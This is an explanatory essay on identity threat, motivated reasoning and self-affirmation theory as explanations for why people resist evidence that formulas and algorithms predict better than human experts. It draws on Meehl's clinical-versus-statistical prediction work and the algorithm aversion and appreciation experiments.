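# Identity threat and resistance to evidence that machines outperform humans

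## What identity threat is, and how to tell it from reasonable doubt

In psychology, an identity threat is an experience that a person takes as harming the value or meaning of who they are, for instance as an expert or as a human being. Psychologists use the idea to explain why people sometimes reject evidence that others find sound, and it could plausibly apply to evidence that machines outperform humans. Suppose a radiologist with twenty years of practice reads a study in which a program found more of the tumours in a set of chest scans than a panel of specialists did, and raised fewer false alarms. She criticises the methods because all the scans came from one hospital and the specialists worked without the patients' histories, and she concludes that the study shows very little.

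Her objections may be correct, and she may also have looked for them because the result stung. If so, she was defensively discounting the evidence, which means giving it less weight because accepting it would hurt her self-image. Defensive discounting is a form of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. A colleague watching her read the article could not tell whether she was doing this, and she might not know herself.

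### Threats to the person, the profession and the species

Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defined identity threat as an experience that someone appraises as indicating "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". Because the threat depends on this appraisal, the same evidence can threaten one radiologist and not another. A radiologist who regards reading scans as the tedious part of the job and advising surgeons as the real work may be relieved to learn that a machine reads scans better.

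A machine's success can threaten a person's identity at three levels: personal competence, profession and humanity. The radiologist thinks of herself as someone who sees what others miss, and the result suggests that this ability is no longer special. Her profession's standing rests on long training, and the result lowers the value of that training however well she reads scans. The result also bears on what only people can do, so even a reader with no medical knowledge may feel the loss. Sherman and Cohen (2006), in *The Psychology of Self-Defense*, similarly distinguish threats to the individual self from threats to collective identities, such as a person's team or racial group. The third level extends their scheme by treating humanity as another such group.

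Park (2023) encourages researchers to ask how a threat at one level of the self affects the others. A person could feel threatened at one level but not at another. A senior specialist who is confident in her own judgment may not feel threatened herself but still resent the result on behalf of younger colleagues. A member of the public cannot feel a threat to a professional skill he never had.

### Steele's theory of self-affirmation

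The most influential account of how people handle such threats is *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation* (1988), by the psychologist Claude Steele. Steele developed it by reinterpreting cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions clash and change one or the other to relieve it.

The theory starts from people's need to experience themselves as "adaptively and morally adequate", a phrase of Steele's that *Individual Differences in Self-Affirmation* (Harris, Griffin and colleagues, 2018) quotes. Sherman and Cohen call this self-integrity, the sense that one is, on the whole, a good and appropriate person. What counts as good and appropriate varies with the culture and the group, so among physicians it may well include being right about diagnoses. The self that people protect includes their roles, values, group memberships, beliefs and goals.

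A threat arises when an event challenges one of these parts and so raises a doubt about the whole. The radiologist can accept the result and change, perhaps by learning to work with the program. She can also deal with the threat directly, by changing what the event means to her. Some ways of doing this keep the information intact, such as treating a failure as a chance to learn. Others are defensive, as when she dismisses the study, denies that it applies to her, or stops reading. Sherman and Cohen point out that defensive responses can be automatic, even unconscious, and can seem perfectly rational. A person who responds defensively may learn nothing from information that mattered.

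Steele's distinctive claim is that the radiologist can also relieve the threat without addressing the study, by turning to another part of her life in which she is plainly adequate. According to the theory, this works because people protect an overall sense of adequacy and care less about their worth in any single domain. *Self-Affirmation* (2013) makes this the premise of the whole account. Harris and colleagues give the example of a smoker whose habit endangers her health and challenges her belief that she acts sensibly. She can offset that challenge by reminding herself that she is a good mother or a talented musician, although neither fact has any bearing on smoking.

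Psychologists turned this claim into an experimental tool. In a self-affirmation exercise, people reflect, usually in a short piece of writing, on a value or strength that matters to them. Participants first report what they care about, and some of them then write about it. In experiments on attitudes to capital punishment, for instance, they described times when a friendship or a sense of humour made them feel good about themselves. The value should be unrelated to the threat. A radiologist who wrote about her diagnostic skill would be rehearsing reasons to doubt the program. If she writes about her children instead, she learns nothing new about tumours or programs, so new information cannot explain why she then judges the study more favourably. According to the theory, she can consider the study's value as evidence because her sense of worth no longer depends on the result.

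Sherman and Cohen argue that if an unrelated affirmation weakens people's usual response to a threat, then a wish to protect self-integrity must have motivated that response. This inference needs some care, because writing warmly about one's family might also improve one's mood or make one more willing to agree with whatever comes next. The theory also allows for the opposite result. Harris and colleagues observe that people who affirm themselves spontaneously may become more open to change, because the threat has lost its force, or may carry on as before, because they feel better without having addressed its source. Based on the experiments, they expected openness to be more common, but they treated the matter as a question for research.

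### Terms for how people use a machine's advice

Researchers who study human judgment have several terms for how people react to machines, most of which describe behaviour without explaining it. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Algorithm appreciation is people's tendency to give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The same doctor may show aversion in one task and automation bias in another, so a general dislike of machines cannot explain all of these reactions.

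Competence denial means rating a machine as less able than the evidence shows, and it is narrower than algorithm aversion. A patient who agrees that a program is more accurate but still wants a human doctor shows aversion without denial. Image concern is people's worry about how others will judge them, as distinct from how they judge themselves. Steele's theory covers both kinds of judgment, since Sherman and Cohen describe people as watchful for events that call their integrity into question in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. The two are still worth separating, because a doctor who hides her use of a program from colleagues but relies on it heavily when alone has no trouble believing that it works.

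The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees advice, and makes a final estimate. The weight is the distance the person moved, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 100 admissions next week. A program forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 110. Her weight on the program's forecast is (110 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the program, 0.5 would mean she split the difference, and 1 would mean she adopted its forecast.

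Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate she is compared with the program. If their errors are unrelated and equally large on average, she would do best to give the two estimates equal weight. If the errors are unrelated but the program's squared errors are typically three times hers, 0.25 is the right weight. The measure is more informative when researchers give two groups the same estimate and tell only one group that it came from a machine. A difference in the weight they give it then shows that the label had an effect, but doesn't explain why.

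### Why resistance alone does not prove a motive

The same problem arises for beliefs, and a short calculation shows it precisely. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. It combines how strongly a person held the belief beforehand, called the prior, with how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

Take two readers who both think there is a 10% chance that a certain machine is better than human experts. Both read a report that it is, and both agree that such a report had a 90% chance of appearing if the machine really is better. They differ on one point. One reader distrusts the source, and thinks that a favourable report had a 50% chance of appearing even if the machine is no better, perhaps because the manufacturer paid for the study. For this reader the new probability is

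(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.09 ÷ 0.54, or about 17%.

The other reader trusts the source and puts the chance of a false favourable report at 10%. The same calculation gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The distrustful reader's estimate has barely moved, yet neither reader made a mistake, and the difference doesn't depend on either of them wanting a particular answer. The gap persists with more evidence. After two independent reports of the same kind, the trusting reader reaches 90% and the distrustful one about 26%. The distrustful reader needs four reports to pass 50%.

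Another reader privately knows that the source is careful, which makes 10% the right figure, but dislikes the conclusion and treats the report as if the figure were 50%. This reader also ends at 17%, so no one can tell the motivated reader from the honestly distrustful one by their final beliefs alone.

Asking readers to judge the quality of the study does not separate identity threat from reasonable doubt either, because a reader who follows Bayes' theorem can also judge the same methods more harshly when the result is surprising. Suppose a reader again starts with a 10% probability that the machine is better, and thinks the research group is equally likely to be careful or careless. Either kind of group detects a better machine 90% of the time. When the machine is no better, a careful group still reports that it is better 10% of the time, and a careless group does so 50% of the time. If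 the group reports that the machine is better, the probability that the group is careful drops from 50% to 25%. If it reports that the machine is no better, that probability rises to 64%.

### The dispute over motivated reasoning

Scholars have argued over this difficulty for decades, mostly using party politics as the example. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) distinguish accuracy goals (wanting to be right) from directional goals (wanting to reach a particular conclusion). A person can hold both at once, and "motivated reasoning" usually refers to cases where the directional goal dominates. People mostly believe what they would like to be true, so an unwelcome finding tends to contradict both a wish and a prior belief. When a study shows people resisting such a finding, researchers cannot tell whether the wish or the prior belief was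 responsible, a problem they call observational equivalence.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two common experimental designs change more than the participant's motivation. In one, researchers describe identical methods as having reached a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, then ask how good the study was. This also changes how plausible the conclusion is. In the other, researchers attribute identical information to the participant's own party or to its opponents, which also changes how far the participant trusts the source. Either change could produce the result without any effect of motivation.

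Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, explains how widely this criticism applies. In an experiment by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, liberals and conservatives judged identical behaviour by protesters, and they disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, depending on which cause the protest supposedly served. This may reflect wishful seeing, but a viewer who sincerely believes that the other side behaves worse would also interpret an ambiguous scene that way. Ordinary errors of inference make such results even harder to interpret. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even if they have little stake in it, as with "Roses are living things". Some defenders of the motivated reasoning explanation reply that the prior beliefs themselves came from wishful thinking. Williams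 answers that this may be true, but the experiments don't show where people's beliefs came from.

Williams still favours motivated reasoning as the explanation. A sufficiently inventive critic can always credit participants with beliefs that make their behaviour look like honest inquiry, so fitting the data cannot be the only standard. A theory should also be simple, explain varied findings and agree with what is known elsewhere. On those grounds, Williams prefers the view that group members want to advance their group's interests and come to reason like its press secretaries without noticing. Unlike Steele's account, this one does not require a threat to self-image. A radiologist who argues against a program because radiologists stand to lose work, influence or income may have a secure self-image, so writing about her children would give her no reason to stop.

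Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about what unbiased reasoning would be. On one view, as Hutmacher and colleagues describe it, people's outlooks usually rest on experience and argument, so it is reasonable to suspect flaws in evidence that contradicts them. On the opposing view, people should judge a study the same way whether or not they like its result. The first view justifies suspicion only to the extent that the outlook is well founded. A specialist who has watched several programs fail in her own clinic has good reason to start out doubtful of a new one, but a specialist who has read only articles by like-minded colleagues does not. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which one they should follow.

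Kahan (2016) proposed stating the disagreement in Bayesian terms, by asking how a person decides the strength of new evidence. An unbiased person uses standards that are independent of the conclusion, a person with confirmation bias relies on existing beliefs, and a motivated reasoner assigns whatever strength serves a goal other than accuracy. An experimenter therefore needs to change the person's goal without changing their beliefs.

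Several recent experiments come close. Michael Thaler, in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), asked participants for a number that they thought the correct answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying the answer was above or below that number, from a source that might or might not be truthful. Since participants thought both messages equally likely, neither gave them a reason to trust the source more. Participants still tended to trust the messages that moved them in the direction they preferred. In four studies with 4,010 participants, Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) compared people who evaluated politically relevant science without knowing the results with people who knew them. Participants had also stated what they believed and what they wanted, so the researchers could compare the two influences. Hutmacher and colleagues report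 that both contributed to biased judgments.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. In Bayesian updating, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final belief. But if a motive biases how people interpret later information, it should matter whether the motive comes before or after that information. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. Endorsements from their own party swayed people more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but the order had no effect. In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned which position they would argue only after reading the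 information, stated willingness to vote for the proposition was about 7% higher in those who had to defend it than in those who had to attack it. Among those who knew their position from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Motives bias reasoning in some settings, but strong group loyalty doesn't guarantee that they have biased a given judgment. It is uncertain how far the political results apply to experts judging machines. A program that reads scans bears directly on a radiologist's sense of competence, while a ballot proposition rarely bears on a voter's. But an expert who expects to defend her field in public resembles the participants who had to argue, and she might read an article selectively for that reason alone.

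### What a convincing test would need

Four conditions together would make a good case that identity threat lowered someone's opinion of evidence.

Researchers have to vary the threat while holding the evidence constant. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, notes that most scholars now agree they need to manipulate motivation experimentally, but that nobody has yet done so cleanly. In a study of radiologists, researchers might have half of them read a passage on how central scan reading is to being a good doctor, then give everyone the same article about a scan-reading program. The passage must not contain information about the program. A news story about hospitals replacing radiologists would threaten them, but it would also be evidence that the program works.

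A test of identity threat has to measure how people judge the evidence, such as how sound they think a study is or how accurate they think the machine is. Willingness to use the machine is not a suitable measure, because a doctor may accept every figure in the study and still refuse to use the program over legal liability or because patients want to talk to a person. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that motivated reasoning is clearest in how people evaluate information. What people choose to read or remember is harder to interpret, since someone may study evidence against their view closely to rebut it.

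The researchers also need to measure the rival explanations, including what participants believed beforehand, how far they trust the source, whether they expect others to see their answers, and what they stand to lose in money or status. Measuring these helps but does not settle the question because, as Hutmacher and colleagues concede, people may state a belief only because they want it to be true.

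Finally, affirmation should remove the effect, and only in people under threat. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that a treatment works differently in different groups. Suppose unthreatened radiologists rate the study 5 out of 7 and threatened ones rate it 3.5. If affirmation raises the threatened group to 5 and leaves the other group unchanged, defensiveness is a good explanation. If it raises both groups by a point, it has probably just made people more generous. Such interactions take large samples to detect reliably, and a single positive result deserves caution. Positive results are also published more often than null ones, and this publication bias inflates the average effect in a literature. Conceptual replications, which retest an idea with different materials or outcomes, offer some protection if researchers publish the failures too.

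### A motive does not refute a critic

Even a study that met all four conditions would not show that the radiologist's objections are wrong. If the scans came from a single hospital, the program may do worse elsewhere, whatever she was feeling when she noticed. Her motive is a reason to check her claims, but knowing her motive is no substitute for checking them. The same applies to the company that sells the program, which has a motive to find the study convincing.

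Motivated critics can even be useful. On one account that Hutmacher and colleagues discuss, people accept welcome information quickly but analyze unwelcome information closely, which can reveal real flaws. But across many studies, a reader who examines only the unwelcome ones may be right about every fault she finds and still end up with a false picture, because she never looked for the same faults in the ones she liked.

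## Clinical psychologists and the formulas that predicted better than they did

The oldest well-documented case of professionals rejecting this kind of evidence comes from clinical psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 comparisons between two ways of predicting how people would behave or respond to treatment. In the clinical method, a psychologist or psychiatrist judges the facts of a case, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues, while in the statistical method someone enters the facts into a fixed formula or table. The formula did as well as the clinicians or better in every study but one, which Meehl scored in the clinicians' favour but which later turned out to be a tie. Most clinicians did not change their methods, and Meehl came to think that their self-image was part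 of the reason.

### What the formulas did

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison of the two methods to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess checked 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as the type of crime, the offender's age and the number of previous offences. He then counted the favourable facts, giving each the same weight. A prisoner's predicted chance of success was the success rate of earlier parolees with the same count. For example, if 85% of earlier parolees with 15 favourable facts had stayed out of trouble, a prisoner with 15 would have an 85% chance.

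Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same 21 facts also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

A rule like this replaces only the step of combining the facts, and people may still have to supply them. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the formula added up 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. The psychiatric staff also met before treatment to predict how each patient would do. Across 343 patients, the formula was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. The formula depended on psychiatric judgments but combined them better than the staff did in their meetings.

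The psychologist Lewis Goldberg later found one reason why. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality questionnaires whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Every equation diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it was based on, because it weighed the scores as that clinician did but without the clinician's inconsistency. The gain was small, but it held up in 15 studies on a variety of tasks.

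### How large the advantage was

Grove and Meehl summarised a much larger review, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. The reviewers counted a difference only if it was big enough to matter, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. By that standard the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In most studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

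A later meta-analysis, restricted to mental health practitioners, covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, with a 13% advantage in the most rigorous set of comparisons. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and how much information was available. Grove and Lloyd concluded in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* that Meehl's verdict had stood up extremely well for half a century.

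Formulas have done less well in medical diagnosis. A review of rules that estimate whether a patient has a particular disease found that they were rarely better than doctors' judgment, although it covered few studies. Rules that cleared more patients generally also missed more cases, so the better method depended on how harmful a missed case was compared with a false alarm.

A clinician who read this evidence fairly would conclude that a formula was unlikely to do worse than she would, and about as likely to tie with clinicians as to beat them. Someone who accepted this but rejected the stronger claim that "formulas beat clinicians" was not denying the evidence.

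### The objections

Grove and Meehl replied to 17 common objections. Several are about evidence, so further studies could settle them. One is that a formula from another clinic may not suit local patients, which resembles the radiologist's complaint about scans from a single hospital. Grove and Meehl answer that a formula with a 20% advantage elsewhere could lose half of it and still predict better than clinicians. A clinic that doubts this can count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Another objection is that clinicians would do better than formulas if they learned from their mistakes. Goldberg tested this by telling judges immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, and they still did much worse than a simple four-variable equation.

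Some of the practical objections were partly right. Grove and Meehl concede that nobody can use a formula that doesn't exist. Meehl had estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But a commercial computer report on a personality questionnaire cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could interpret the same questionnaire in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

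Other objections rest on misunderstandings, such as the idea that mathematics assumes a completely predictable world. Statistics is useful because the world is not completely predictable, but a clinician with little statistical training could make this mistake without any wish to protect herself.

Three of the objections read like self-protection. Some clinicians said that the studies did not apply to them, which Grove and Meehl call "considerable professional narcissism". If 20 studies test five clinicians each and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula, a clinician needs a record of her own results before she can claim to be one of the exceptions. Others said that their real goal was to understand patients, not to predict their behavior, or that a formula would make a human relationship cold and mechanical. No finding about accuracy could count against either claim. Grove and Meehl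 reply that a doctor can choose a drug on statistical grounds and still be kind to the patient. In their view, a clinician who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting her own feelings ahead of the patient's good.

Even these objections have innocent explanations. A clinician may value the relationship for the patient's sake. One who thinks she is unusually accurate may rarely learn how her patients fared, and may remember her successes better than her failures. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, note that clinicians believe accuracy improves with training and experience, whereas researchers have generally concluded that it does not. A psychologist with twenty years of practice could therefore overrate herself by trusting a common belief in her profession.

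### "This case is different"

The objection Grove and Meehl took most seriously is that averages reveal little about an individual. They reject the crude form of this objection, because a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds would not be satisfied to hear that he is unique and the percentages don't matter. But a clinician may know something important that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

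A clinician who overrides a formula to allow for such exceptions improves on its accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Suppose the two make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and disagree about 200 of them, so that exactly one is right in each of those 200 cases. If the clinician is right in 120, she makes 40 more correct predictions than the formula, but if she is right in 90, she makes 20 fewer. Clinicians have rarely been more accurate than formulas, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. This follows only for studies in which the formula was more accurate. Where the two tied, the departures must have been right about half the time.

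Grove and Meehl also recognised that the totals could hide good exceptions. For example, 40 of the 200 disagreements might be deliberate exceptions by the clinician, who is right in 30 of them. The other 160 might arise because she weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, and she is right in only 60 of those. She would still finish 20 behind the formula, although her exceptions were worth making. In that case she should follow the formula except when she has a clear reason not to. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

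A broken leg is easy to verify, and everyone agrees on what it prevents. Few facts about a patient's personality or family are like that. But a clinician may overestimate how often she has found a "broken leg" for reasons other than protecting her self-image. She can easily recall the cases in which she would have corrected the formula, but may never think to count those in which she would have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

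### Why Meehl thought clinicians resisted

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, proposed that clinicians use fixed rules to turn a pattern of test scores into a description of the patient, and reported that they found the idea shocking. He returned to the causes of clinicians' resistance in a 1986 retrospective on what he called his "disturbing little book". In 1989 he and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust presented the statistical case to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. His 1996 paper with Grove gives six explanations for the resistance.

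One reason clinicians resist the formulas is fear for their jobs. If two social workers with a formula could do the work of 20 who write reports for judges, the other 18 might lose their jobs. Another reason is self-concept. Grove and Meehl give the example of senior partners in a law firm who learn that paralegals with a few years' experience can predict an appeal court's rulings as well as the partners can. Grove and Meehl suggest that the partners would be unhappy even if their jobs were guaranteed. Clinicians also grow attached to theories, and would feel cognitive dissonance on learning that a table with no theory behind it predicts just as well. Some think that formulas dehumanise patients. People in general seem to resent computers that rival human minds, and a chess program's victory over a grandmaster can bother people who barely play.

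The sixth explanation, which Grove and Meehl consider probably the most important, is poor education. They argue that most clinical training programs did not teach students to demand scientific proof, and that many practitioners did not know anyone had compared the two methods. They add that this would be more than enough to explain the resistance even if clinicians had no motive for it. Clinicians who had never heard of the studies could not have been discounting them defensively.

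The explanations that involve identity cover all three levels of threat, to the clinician's own skill, to the standing of her profession, and to the standing of human beings. But Meehl inferred the motives from what clinicians said and did. Neither he nor Grove varied the threat while keeping the evidence the same, or measured what clinicians believed before they saw the evidence. The law firm example comes closest to a proper test, because it removes the risk to income to see whether the discomfort remains. It is a thought experiment, though, and partners who felt uncomfortable might still believe the result.

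Meehl's own career is some evidence against a simple identity explanation. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) describes himself as a practising psychotherapist who was listed in the telephone directory. As head of his university department, he hired people to teach clinical psychology only if they also practised it. Grove and Meehl say that many of the researchers who ran comparisons, including Meehl, had wanted the clinicians to win. Evidently, people with a strong clinical identity could accept that the formulas predicted better. Perhaps their standing as scientists made the result less threatening, as Steele's theory would suggest, or perhaps they understood statistics better. It is impossible to tell which from this history, because the same people had both advantages.

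Clinicians may also have kept to their methods because of legal liability and clients' expectations, which can stop a doctor from using a program even if she believes in it. If a patient commits suicide after leaving hospital, a psychiatrist who followed customary practice can say so in court, but one who relied on a table against her colleagues' advice may have to justify that choice. Clients may expect an expert to listen to them and then decide, and may go elsewhere if she consults a formula.

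### How far practice changed

By 1996, according to Grove and Meehl, only a minority of practitioners accepted the case for statistical prediction. Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist and prominent critic of that case, had argued with Meehl for decades but conceded in 1986, writing that clinicians who still thought they could predict better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and at times unethical.

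Formulas have since become more common in some specialties, usually as aids to judgment. Clinicians who assess the risk of violence increasingly use standardised tools to supplement their own opinion. Some researchers in that field argue that comparisons of accuracy treat these clinicians unfairly, because their job is to manage risk, not forecast it. If a psychologist judges a man dangerous and arranges treatment that keeps him from violence, her judgment will look like an error. Grove and Meehl replied to a similar objection that anyone who chooses a treatment is already predicting that it will help. That is true, but it does not settle how to score a prediction of violence when treatment prevented the violence.

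Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, suggest that simple rules of thumb could bridge the gap between clinicians and formulas. Clinicians might accept such rules more readily because they can apply them in their heads, without handing the decision to a machine.

A clinician who uses a formula as an aid can also overrule it. That freedom may make formulas easier to accept, but overruling them can lose much of their advantage in accuracy. In studies that gave experts the formula's prediction before they made their own, the experts still did not outperform the formula.

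## Forecasters who saw an algorithm make mistakes

Meehl had to guess why clinicians rejected the formulas, but laboratory experiments can test how seeing a formula's record affects people's willingness to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports the best-known experiments of this kind, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, although the model was more accurate than they were.

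### The experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read the applications of real business students, which included test scores, interview quality and work experience. They predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates on a measure that combined grades, the respect of fellow students and early career success. They learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model to make the same predictions from the same information.

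The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers. A third group made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

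In the second experiment, the researchers showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied the payment rule. In experiments 3a and 3b, online participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers and bet on a single forecast worth up to $1. In experiment 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger. The researchers matched each participant with one person from the first experiment and showed them exactly what that person had seen.

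| Experiment | Task | Participants | Alternative to the model | Average error of the model | Average error of the person | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 | 26.6 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Business students | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 | 28.6 | Not tested |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.3 | 0.15 |
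| 4 | Business students | 354 | A stranger | 22.0 | 26.6 | 0.23 |

Errors are in percentiles for the students and in ranks for the states. The last column gives the phi coefficient, calculated from the published test statistics, comparing the choices of people who had seen both sets of forecasts with those of people who had not seen the model's. It runs from 0 (seeing the model's forecasts made no difference to the choice) to 1 (seeing them completely determined the choice).

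In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. The effect was sometimes modest. In experiment 3b, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce bets on that person, although those errors were larger than the model's.

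Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference in experiment 3a was small enough to be due to chance. But some of them may not have noticed that the model did better. Its average error was about 23 percentiles, compared with about 27 for the human forecasts, and an honest observer could easily have lost track of which was ahead over 15 forecasts. The effect was weakest in the airline task, where the model's lead was much easier to see because people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

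### Choosing a stranger over the model

The fourth experiment matters most for identity threat because the human forecasts people could bet on were an anonymous stranger's. People who bet on their own forecasts may be protecting a belief in their own skill, but that motive can't explain a bet on a stranger's. Seeing the model's forecasts still lowered people's confidence in it, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale relative to people who had not seen them, compared with about 0.5 points in the first experiment.

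The effect on choices was smaller than in the first experiment, and people were more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger in people it threatens to replace. They also warn against comparing the two experiments, because participants were not randomly assigned between them.

On a scale where 3 meant that the person and the model were equal and 5 meant that the person was much better, participants in the second experiment gave themselves 3.9 for learning from mistakes and 3.7 for finding underappreciated candidates. Those in the fourth gave a stranger 3.8 and 4.0. Participants evidently held these beliefs about human forecasters in general, which suggests that self-flattery does not explain the ratings. They also recognized some of the model's strengths, rating it better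 at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

Disappointment may account for part of the effect. Participants in experiment 3b who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. In fact the model got 6 right and participants got 2. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 16 and 9. Both expectations were roughly half as high as in the first group, and so was the model's expected lead. Someone with no stake in the matter could revise their expectations in the same way.

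Differences in confidence don't explain everything. Among people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. They may have been loyal to human beings as a group, in which case the model would have threatened their identity as humans. They may also have thought that a person could still improve, or just felt more comfortable with one. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other.

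### The effect of a little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some control over its forecasts. Participants predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a mathematics test, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. In a second experiment, on airline passengers, the share choosing the model rose from 47% to at least 75% with either kind of control.

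A third experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Participants with the 2-percentile limit moved forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

A change of 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that misses by 17.5, so a wish to fix its mistakes is a poor explanation. Perhaps having a small say in the result lets people see the forecasts as partly their own, which preserves their sense of competence. That would fit an identity account, but a general dislike of giving up control could also explain the behavior, and people may feel that dislike even when they take no special pride in their forecasting.

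In these three experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy. Being allowed to adjust the model led people to use it but did not improve their opinion of it. Those who refused the fixed version were therefore averse to the model but probably not denying its competence. Beliefs changed in a fourth experiment, in which people first used the model for a round of forecasts. Those who had been free to modify it tolerated its errors better and were more likely to think it superior.

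### Algorithm appreciation

People often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's if they have not seen the algorithm fail. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read advice that the answer was 163 pounds (it was 164), and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. Both labels were truthful, because the advice was an average of many people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

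The same preference appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

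Another experiment measured how much people's willingness to choose an algorithm depends on whether the alternative is themselves or someone else. The researchers used the airline task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people to choose before they had made or seen any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Because the researchers assigned people to these choices at random, the gap of 22 percentage points is a fair estimate of how much being the alternative reduces people's willingness to choose the algorithm.

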